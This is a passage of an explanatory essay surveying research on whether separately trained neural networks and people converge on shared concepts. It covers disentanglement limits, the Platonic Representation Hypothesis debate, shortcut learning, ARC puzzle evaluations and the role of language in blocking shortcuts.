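The theorem about yes-or-no questions gives a more direct reason to expect agreement. Suppose one learner has to decide whether x and x + y are greater than zero, as before, and another has to decide whether y and x − y are. For the point (2, 1), the second learner's distances are 1 and 0.71, which also determine both coordinates. The two learners share no task and have never exchanged a message, but a linear formula could translate one learner's map into the other's. They could also use different senses, as long as each sense conveys every factor.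 Vafidis and colleagues suggest that this is why people who face similar everyday tasks represent the world in similar ways, and perhaps why large neural networks do too.

Two people can share a representation without sharing every concept defined on it. For example, two fruit sellers may represent ripeness in the same way but disagree about when a banana is ripe, because one sells to bakers and the other to supermarkets. Their concepts should match more closely if they face the same tasks, with the same cutoff for ripeness. Otherwise, they may need to talk, or learn from the same people, to agree on which bananas are ripe.

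Even learners with the same task can differ in what they represent most strongly. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes two monkeys that followed visual cues that signalled whether to repeat or change their last response. One monkey's neurons carried a stronger signal for the shape of the cue, and the other's for the rule it stood for. Simulated networks resembled the first monkey if they learned the task quickly and the second if they needed more training. The researchers had no neural recordings from the monkeys' training, but the second monkey had also taken longer to learn.

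## Do networks trained without communication converge on the same concepts?

A learner that has to answer enough varied questions will form a representation of the world's latent factors, but that representation doesn't show which directions in it to name. Many learners can only observe instead of answering questions. If two of them arrived at the same concepts without communicating, the structure of the world could explain why.

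### What observation alone can't settle

Researchers call a representation "disentangled" if changing one latent factor, such as an object's position, changes only one part of the representation. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled observations alone.

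Suppose fruits vary in sweetness, x, and softness, y. Each follows the standard bell curve, and knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Now define two new quantities:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

How common a fruit is depends only on x² + y², which always equals u² + v². So u and v also follow the standard bell curve, and knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. A world whose fruits really varied in u and v could therefore produce exactly the same photographs, equally often. But a fruit that gets sweeter without getting softer changes in both u and v, so a learner that has separated sweetness from softness has mixed up u and v. It can't work out which pair is real from photographs alone, however many it sees.

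The theorem applies to any set of independent, continuous factors, and there are always infinitely many alternatives. Some of them bend the map as well as rotating it, so observation constrains the map even less than the varied yes-or-no questions did.

The real world may have structure that a learner can exploit. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that this takes assumptions about both the model, so that it settles on a particular solution, and the data, so that this solution is the right one. Locatello and colleagues mention extra signals that can also help, such as information about which observations belong together, interaction with the world, and the order of events in time. Suppose a learner knows that two fruits are equally sweet but differ in softness. The fruits then differ in both u and v, so only the first description has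 a factor that stays the same. Squeezing a fruit could provide a similar hint, because it changes the softness but not the sweetness. Bernardi's monkeys also had a hint of this kind, since trials in the same context tended to occur close together in time. A word can be such a signal too, as when an adult tells a child that two fruits are both sweet.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks to compress pictures into ten numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. They used six methods designed to keep the factors separate, and started each network from one of 50 random starting points. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Without labels, they found no reliable way to tell which networks had separated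 the factors well. The networks were small and the pictures simple, but the result shows that networks with the same data and design can learn different factors.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Turning a map by 45 degrees, as in the fruit example, doesn't change the distance between any two points on it. Two networks can therefore use different factors and still match completely on which fruits are alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging in this second sense, on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be recovering the real things behind them.

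Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

- Training on more tasks and data leaves fewer possible representations, which is Cao and Yamins's argument about hard tasks.
- If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to come close to it.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly, which would stop them from using their extra capacity to go their separate ways.

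But the few representations that remain need not be alike, and the second cause assumes that a single best representation exists.

To measure agreement, the researchers show two networks the same n items and find each item's k nearest neighbours in each network's representation. The score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

(1/nk) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of neighbours of item *i* in the two networks, and the vertical bars denote the number of items in both sets. To compare a vision network with a language model, they give the vision network a picture and the language model its caption, and treat the two as the same item.

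Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. At that score, the networks shared an average of 1.6 out of ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 pictures, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

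They also show mathematically how learners with different senses could converge. Their idealised learner sees a sequence of events and learns which ones tend to occur close together. It represents events *a* and *b* as lists of numbers, f(a) and f(b), and training makes the similarity between them approach

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that two neighbouring observations are *a* and *b*. If each event makes up 10% of observations, chance would put them together in 1% of neighbouring pairs. If they actually occur together in 4% of pairs, the ratio is 4 and the learner represents them as similar. A learner trained on pictures and another trained on sentences will find the same ratios, as long as each event has exactly one picture and one sentence of its own. This doesn't contradict Locatello's theorem, because the learners' data includes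 which events occur close together, and they converge only on similarities, not on separate factors.

Researchers made a map of colours based on which ones appear near each other in photographs. The map roughly matched both human colour perception and the maps they obtained from language models. The similarities among colours can therefore be derived from photographs without any words.

The proof doesn't extend easily to abstract concepts, because it assumes that each event has its own sentence. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" violates this assumption because it fits many photographs. Abstraction always does this, since it drops details that distinguish one case from another. Huh and colleagues accept that abstract concepts require a more nuanced version of their hypothesis, and ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also found that more detailed captions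 brought language models closer to vision networks, as one would expect if missing information limits agreement.

### How much of the similarity is chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger networks can look more alike merely because they are larger. The problem mainly affects global measures, which compare the similarities among all the items. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which can be calculated by adding up the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, then dividing by a similar total for each network compared with itself. Squares can't be negative, so accidental covariances add up instead of cancelling out.

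If the units respond independently and at random, each squared covariance averages about 1/n, where n is the number of items. For two networks with d units each, CKA then comes to about

(d/n) / (1 + d/n)

With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated networks of 256 units would score about 0.2, and two of 1,024 units would score 0.5. Units in real networks vary together, which lowers these chance scores, but they still tend to rise with the number of units.

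Neighbour overlap has a much smaller chance score, which doesn't depend on width. If the two networks' neighbours are unrelated, each of a picture's k neighbours in one network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k neighbours in the other, where n is the number of pictures. For ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, the chance score is about 1%.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

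To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times to find a threshold *c* that unrelated items would exceed only 5% of the time. If the original score *s* is above *c*, the corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c). Otherwise, it is zero. For example, an original score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

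Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and how good the language model was from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Further tests suggested that the networks agreed about which items were neighbours but not about how far apart they were. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which items are near each other. This is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, and it keeps Huh's main evidence, neighbour overlap.

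### Local or global, relations or distances?

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues pointed out that Gröger's comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and doesn't depend on exact distances, whereas CKA is global and does. To separate the two, they built a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances. For each network they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, and then counted the links that two networks' trees shared.

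This overlap also grew with model size after correction. The researchers then made the measures stricter by giving less credit for a shared link or neighbour if its length differed between the two networks. At a moderate setting, a 10% difference in length reduced the credit to 39%, and at a setting ten times stricter it left almost none. Any such penalty lowers the scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank on both the local and the global measure as the penalty grew. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relations at every scale and much less on distances.

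In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied to both papers in October. They showed that a minimum spanning tree must contain the link from every item to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so most of the global agreement You reported was local agreement. The networks shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this remaining agreement grew with model size.

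Their objection to Gröger concerns the search for the best pair of layers. The chance score for CKA depends on how many independent directions a layer's activity varies in, so it differs between layers. The layers with the highest chance scores tend to set the threshold for the highest score, but they may not be the layers that match. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model's is 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40. After correction, the small model scores 0.38 and the larger one 0.25. If the larger model's 0.55 came from a layer whose own threshold was 0.20, comparing that layer alone would have given the model 0.44.

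Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows how consistently CKA rose with model size, where 1 means that it always rose and −1 that it always fell:

| Family | Before correction | After correcting the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the networks, the corrected trend stayed positive in all four families. The correction method may therefore have caused the loss of global convergence.

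That doesn't establish global convergence. There were only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant trend. Shi and colleagues had predicted that correcting each pair of layers before taking the highest score would keep LLaMA-1's trend positive, but it fell to −0.88. When they left out a step that clips extreme activity, BLOOMZ's mid-layer trends in agreement reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap, so even the local trend is less secure than it looks. All four families date from 2023 or earlier, so these tests don't show what happens in today's much larger models.

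Another disagreement concerns the number of pictures. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap collapses on much larger collections unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion. Shi and colleagues saw the same effect. The typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384.

They attribute the fall at least partly to the scale of the comparison. In a small collection, a dog's ten nearest neighbours might include most of the other dogs. In a huge one, they might be ten nearly identical photographs chosen from thousands of dogs, and a caption rarely contains enough detail to pick out the same ten. Relative to chance, the score rises, from about twice the chance level for 256 pictures (0.091) to about 14 times the chance level for 16,384 (0.0085). The coarser comparison is more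 relevant to shared concepts, since even people who sort animals in the same way can disagree about which are most alike.

### Shared attributes and what they represent

Agreement about neighbours could come from agreement about what attributes things have. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that a network represents an object roughly as a sum of its attributes:

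representation = m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + … + noise

Each *a* is the network's direction for one attribute, such as "yellow" or "has wings", and each *m* is how strongly the network represents that attribute in this object. Only a few of the possible attributes apply to any one object. Which ones apply is a fact about the object, so it should be the same in all good networks, but the directions and strengths depend on how each network was built and trained. If the noise is small and the directions hardly overlap, objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in every network, though their exact distances can differ.

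To test the idea, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe another network's activity using a few active features at a time. These descriptions often agreed more across networks than the original activity did. Networks also agreed more about common words than rare ones, as expected if scarce data makes representations noisier. Of the results in these papers, this is the closest to a claim that separate networks share concepts. But sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few attributes apply at a time. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that such methods also implicitly assume that learning recovers whatever generated the data. Locatello's theorem shows that observations alone can't justify this second assumption.

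The philosophers Landau and Keren (2026) raise a further objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They argue that similar patterns of activity don't show what the activity represents. If a state occurs when a network sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light, it could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it could correctly represent "dog or badly lit horse". Comparing the network with a second one doesn't settle which is right if both react in the same way. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how later parts of the network use the state, and whether that use explains success and failure at a task. This fits the idea that a concept is a way of grouping cases to decide what to do with them. Neither CKA nor neighbour overlap directly tests whether a network uses its groupings this way.

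*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. The objection is mainly to how Huh and colleagues describe the end point of convergence, and it doesn't affect their measurements.

### Do networks group things as people do?

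Networks could agree with one another and still group things differently from people. Neighbour overlap is also a poor test of broad categories, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 pictures is about 1% of the collection, while a concept such as "animal" might cover a third of it. Two networks could agree on every picture's neighbours even if only one of them placed all the animals together.

In 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared vision networks with people at several levels of abstraction. They asked people to pick the odd one out of three pictures. Some sets required a broad distinction between kinds of things, some a fine distinction within one category, and others a judgement about the boundary between categories. The networks differed from people most clearly on the more abstract distinctions. They tended to capture broad similarities, such as dogs and fish both being animate,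 less well than local ones, such as those between breeds of dog.

The researchers then trained one network to imitate human judgements and used its answers to adjust others. The adjusted networks matched people better at all the levels tested and improved at several other tasks, including recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of images. The networks could evidently represent the broad categories, but their original training had not led them to do so. Human judgements supplied the missing structure, much as labels do in Bengio's theory. This doesn't show that only communication could have supplied it. A learner that had to catch prey and avoid predators might well learn to distinguish animate from inanimate things without communicating.

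### Language in the training data

Most of the networks in this debate learned at least partly from human communication. A language model learns from text that people wrote to be understood, so every comparison between a language model and a vision network involves human communication on at least one side. Many of the vision networks also learned partly from language. Of the five kinds that Gröger and colleagues used, one learned from human category labels, another (CLIP) learned to match pictures with captions, and a third was a version of CLIP trained further on labels. The other two, MAE and DINOv2, learned from pictures alone.

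Learning from captions seems to make a vision network's similarities more like those in text. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, matched language models more closely than other vision networks did, and that the match weakened after further training to classify pictures. But networks trained on pictures alone also matched language models more closely than chance would predict, so captions can't explain all of the match. Human interests still shape these networks' training data, because people decide what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the frame.

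A fairer test would compare only networks trained without labels, captions or text. It would also need to check whether the networks group new cases the same way, not only whether their representations are similar.

### Chess concepts from self-play

AlphaZero comes closer to learning without communication. This DeepMind program learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games or commentary. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that they could read many human chess concepts from its internal activity, such as whether a king was safe. Players had developed and taught these concepts over centuries, and AlphaZero came to represent them because they help to win games. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because AlphaZero and human players face exactly the same task. The method can also find only concepts that the researchers already know to look for.

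In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They searched its internal activity for directions that distinguished the lines of play it selected from worse alternatives in its search. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the program could learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions, and if the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

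Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, then tried new positions, and all four did better than they had the first time. The test was small and had no comparison group that practised on other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles.

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, AlphaZero had formed abstractions that nobody had taught it, and people could learn them from examples without having a word for them. But sharing the concepts took a good deal of communication, because the researchers had to find them, check that they were teachable and choose positions that made them clear. The players had not arrived at these concepts on their own, despite spending their lives playing chess.

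## How do shortcuts avoid abstraction, and can language block them?

Separately trained networks may represent pictures in similar ways because they have found the same structure in the world, or because they have taken the same shortcut. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training cases but relies on a feature other than the intended one, so it fails where the two features don't occur together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grassland but not on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there.

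Animals take shortcuts too. Rats once found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour despite their poor colour vision.

A network that relies on grass to recognize cows has done part of what abstraction requires, because it has found a feature that most pictures of cows share. But that feature doesn't transfer to new cases.

### Why training can't tell two rules apart

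Suppose a network learns to tell cats from elephants using 1,000 photographs. Every cat has a cat's shape and fur, and every elephant has an elephant's shape and wrinkled skin. A rule based on shape and a rule based on texture classify every photograph the same way, so they have the same error. Training changes the weights only to reduce that error, so it can't favour shape just because shape is the intended feature. If the network learns texture first, the error falls and little error is left to push it towards shape.

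Now suppose that 100 of the photographs show cats with elephant skin or elephants with fur, and that shape gives the right answer. The texture rule still scores 90%. A large network could also memorise the 100 exceptions and score 100% in training without learning to use shape on new pictures.

| New test pictures | Shape rule | Texture rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture always agree | 100% | 100% |
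| They conflict in 10% of pictures | 100% | 90% |
| Texture is random | 100% | 50% |
| They always conflict | 100% | 0% |

Researchers usually test a network on pictures from the same collection as its training pictures, which corresponds to one of the first two rows. The shortcut is clearly visible only in the last two.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. A simple network learned to tell them apart by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature.

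A designer can sometimes rule out a shortcut in advance. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere in a picture, could not have used location in this way. Collecting more pictures is less reliable, because the new ones may also show cows on grass.

### Which features networks prefer

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract that feature. Each of their artificial examples had two underlying features. The "core" feature indicated the right category 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature did so at most that often. They converted both into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut easier to extract by amplifying its contribution to the list.

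When two imperfect features both carry information, a good learner should use both, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would. When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the amplified feature. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive.

This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks were relatively unbiased, but one layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. A standard vision network showed the same bias on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. It relied too much on the larger object, even when that object's colour was the less reliable guide. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, which may explain why networks often rely on them.

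Differences in setup may reconcile these results with the experiment by Vafidis and colleagues, in which networks separated two factors despite a correlation of 0.97. Those networks had to answer several questions that depended on the factors in different proportions, so they could not answer them all using one factor. Hermann's networks had to answer only one question, and one of their features was much easier to extract.

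### Right answers from unintended rules

A shortcut is harder to detect when nobody knows in advance which feature the learner might use. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked language models to state the rule behind their answers to puzzles from ConceptARC. These puzzles are about simple concepts such as inside and outside, and are modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

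In one puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. The models received each colour as an arbitrary number from 0 to 9. Claude Sonnet 4 found the numbers that occurred least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest. This rule gave the right answer and fitted all the examples, but it would fail if somebody numbered the colours differently.

The researchers classified the rules by hand. This table covers the models' results when they received the grids as numbers and could run computer code:

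| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

o3 produced correct grids slightly more often than people did, but its correct grids were much more likely to come from a rule that the puzzle's designers had not intended.

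The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of these were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw coloured grids, and might have noticed patterns in the numbers if they had received those instead. A model may not have used the rule it stated, although the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases checked.

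Scores can also underestimate a model's ability to abstract. With pictures as input, o3 produced the correct grid only 29% of the time but the intended rule 40% of the time. It often found the rule but failed to apply it correctly.

Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" to see how much a model depended on the numbers themselves. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. They suggest that the model had adapted too closely to the usual format. This preliminary test doesn't rule out that symbols are also harder for a language model to process.

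### What a high score can show

Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these benchmarks, reported a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the average person scores 60% on it, although each puzzle was solved by at least one person. A score of 92.5% is good evidence that a model can find rules that work on a wide range of puzzles. It doesn't show whether those rules are the intended ones, or whether the model could use them for anything other than filling in a grid. The 27% figure for o3 may not apply to newer models, which could rely on unintended rules more or less often.

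Testing each rule several times gives better evidence of whether a model has learned it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best freely downloadable model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. The lower figure could partly reflect careless mistakes rather than missing rules, since a model that knew every rule but made random mistakes in 10% of grids would solve all ten in only 35% of puzzles.

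Another way is to ask for different uses of the same rule. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) had five models write each puzzle's rule as a program, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result. The models solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

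Part of this drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. To check whether testing different uses mattered, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Five different tests revealed a failure slightly more often than the same test repeated five times (25.5% versus 20.2%).

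The researchers also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. The model also started each test afresh, without seeing the program it had written, so it may have found the rule on one attempt and missed it on another, rather than failing to use a rule it knew.

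People don't always find the intended rule either. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) used short programs to reconstruct the rules behind people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. The results suggest that people often settle on a simpler rule than the intended one.

### A correct rule stored in a disorderly way

A network can also answer every possible question correctly and still have a poor representation of what it has learned. This differs from a shortcut, which fails on some test cases. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of poor representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured if the network handles one regularity separately in several places, and entangled if changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent.

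Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function y = |x| as an illustration. Let r(x) equal x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Two networks could compute the function like this:

- y = k[r(x) + r(−x)], with k = 1
- y = a r(x) + b r(−x), with a = b = 1

The two networks produce identical outputs. Suppose new data shows that the slope for positive x should be 1.2. The first network can change k, which corrects both sides and keeps the function symmetrical. The second network changes only *a*, so it learns nothing about negative x. The second network is fractured but not entangled. In an entangled network, learning the new slope would also distort the function for negative x.

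Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the position of a point and returns the point's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One of these networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would produce the next generation. The researchers then trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull.

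The two skulls looked the same, but the networks produced them differently. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appeared in early layers, and some units corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network's units had disorderly, patchy patterns, with little symmetry before the final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but doing so in the trained network only distorted the picture.

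A network can be orderly in a way that its single units don't reveal. Vafidis's networks, for example, represented separate factors even though most units responded to a mixture of them. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. Their trained network still looked disorderly, and the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways.

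The cause of the difference is less clear. The Picbreeder network had many ancestors, chosen by people who liked how their pictures varied, whereas the second network had to copy one finished picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that ordinary training methods may not always produce disorder. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) obtained partly orderly networks with ordinary training when they used a suitable number of layers and removed units that duplicated one another. The pattern of the remaining connections mattered more than their number.

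Evolution doesn't necessarily produce order either. According to the blog Emerging Scholars (2025), many genes influence many traits, which sounds more like entanglement than order. The human breeders may not have been essential. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents chose the pictures, and a skull they evolved changed more smoothly than one produced by direct training.

Lehman and Stanley provide stronger evidence that disorder matters. They repeatedly retrained networks on one part of a function or picture, switching between a variation and the original, and checked what happened to the rest. Orderly networks forgot much less than disorderly ones. New networks trained to copy the orderly internal patterns also forgot less, which suggests that the organisation itself was responsible. But the benefit depended on the new pattern fitting that organisation, and even an orderly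 network could break if the change was too large.

All these networks were tiny, and Lehman and Stanley were also among the researchers who proposed the original hypothesis. The evidence for disorder in language models is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly all three times but got the same sum wrong three times when it was about chickens, ducks and geese. Better answers from later models wouldn't prove that the disorder has gone, which makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone.

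### Explanations, descriptions and captions

If Bengio is right about hints, having to predict someone's words could help a learner out of a shortcut.

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that had to find the odd one out among several objects. In one version, the odd object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so any of these features would identify it. Agents trained only on rewards tended to rely on the easiest feature. Other agents also had to predict an explanation, such as that the object was correct because its shape was unique. When the researchers later made one object odd in colour, another in shape and another in texture, these agents tended to choose the one that was odd in the feature their explanations had mentioned.

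The explanations worked because the agents couldn't predict them from the easy feature. The odd object might be a red triangle in one round and a red square in another, so an agent that ignored shape couldn't predict the word for the shape. In the example with cats and elephants, predicting the phrase "cat-shaped" would not help, because texture predicts it perfectly. Language can help an agent choose between two rules that fit equally well only if the words provide information the shortcut doesn't.

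The most useful kind of explanation also depended on the task. In a three-dimensional world, descriptions of objects' properties helped more than explanations of why a choice had earned a reward. When agents had to learn to carry out experiments, they learned nothing on the hard levels without explanations of the reward, though adding descriptions to these explanations helped further.

A program that already knew the right feature supplied the explanations, so these agents didn't have to make themselves understood. The experiment supports Bengio's claim about hints, but it doesn't show that communication pressure would lead a speaker to give good hints.

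*Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) suggests that the help doesn't have to come in words. Sreejan Kumar and colleagues trained agents to uncover patterns on a board of hidden tiles. Agents that also learned to predict people's descriptions of the patterns behaved more like people than agents trained with artificial descriptions did. But predicting computer programs that generated the patterns had a similar effect, provided the programs could reuse learned pieces such as lines and shapes. The benefit therefore seems to come from compact, reusable concepts, which language often contains but other codes can too. The patterns themselves also reflected what people find natural, so human preferences entered the experiment even without words.

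Captions help less than explanations do. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, is unusually accurate on pictures that differ from its training data, and researchers had wondered whether language was the reason. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues compared training with and without captions on the same collection of pictures. Captions had little or no effect on this robustness, but switching to another collection had a large effect. The size of the training set and the method of matching pictures with text didn't explain CLIP's advantage either.

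This result concerns the choice of pictures, and doesn't prove that variety makes one collection better than another. Captions unsurprisingly failed to block shortcuts. Someone who writes "a cow in a meadow" isn't trying to explain what makes the animal a cow, and a network can match that caption using the grass. Language did help indirectly, because captions make it much easier to assemble a large collection of pictures.

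More examples can help without any language. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, it got 18% of the test grids right and solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, those figures rose to 77% and 58%. The researchers had suspected that three examples led the network to learn partial rules or shortcuts. The improvement fits that explanation, although the extra examples could also have helped the network apply rules it had already partly learned.

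One sentence can teach a person that shape is the feature that matters, which might otherwise take many unusual pictures to learn. But the person must already understand the word "shape", and the speaker must know which feature matters. A speaker who has learned the shortcut instead will pass on the shortcut.

### When would a listener expose a shortcut?

Suppose a speaker sees a target animal and has to help a listener pick it out from a second animal. One target in ten has the skin of a different species. The second animal is always ordinary and differs from the target in both shape and texture. The speaker relies on texture, so it uses its word for elephants when the target is a cat with an elephant's skin.

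If the listener can also see texture, it picks the wrinkled animal. The pair can score 100% this way, so learning about shape would earn the speaker no extra reward. If the listener sees only outlines, it looks for an elephant, but the choices may be a cat and a dog, so it has to guess. The pair will then score about 95%, but could score 100% if the speaker named the shape.

A listener whose input lacks the misleading feature can therefore expose a shortcut, but only if that feature and the intended one don't always occur together. If every wrinkled animal were an elephant, the word would always lead the listener to the right outline, and the pair would score 100% while still using the shortcut. For the same reason, giving two networks differently altered photographs stopped them from communicating about noise.

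Similarly, two doctors who rely on the metal token in their hospital's X-rays could agree about every X-ray without either of them recognising pneumonia. A colleague at another hospital, where the token is different or missing, would soon notice that their diagnoses didn't work there.

People talk to both kinds of listener. They differ in what they have seen and what they need to do, so a shortcut that works for one person often fails for another. But people who share a culture also share many misleading associations. When most people believed that whales were fish, a speaker who called a whale a fish would have been understood.

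A fractured representation is even harder for a listener to detect, because the speaker's answers may all be correct. The listener would have to teach the speaker something new in one situation, then see whether the speaker applies it in others.

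## Do language models keep human concepts when no person must understand them?

A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of a text. Nobody has to understand its predictions, so at this stage it is under no communication pressure. But the people who wrote the text usually wanted readers to understand them, so their words already follow categories that people share. In Bengio's terms, the training text is an enormous collection of hints. A model could therefore acquire human concepts by learning to predict this text, even if nobody has ever had to understand the model.

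Developers then train most models further. Some of this training rewards answers that people like, which favors answers they can understand, but some rewards only a correct answer or a completed task. A model that learned its concepts from human text might keep them through the second kind of training, or might lose them once nothing rewards it for being understood.

### Robins, penguins and the word "bird"

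People agree that robins and penguins are both birds but consider a robin the better example. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) reported that early models matched such judgments only modestly and distinguished typical from atypical members of a category much less sharply than people do.

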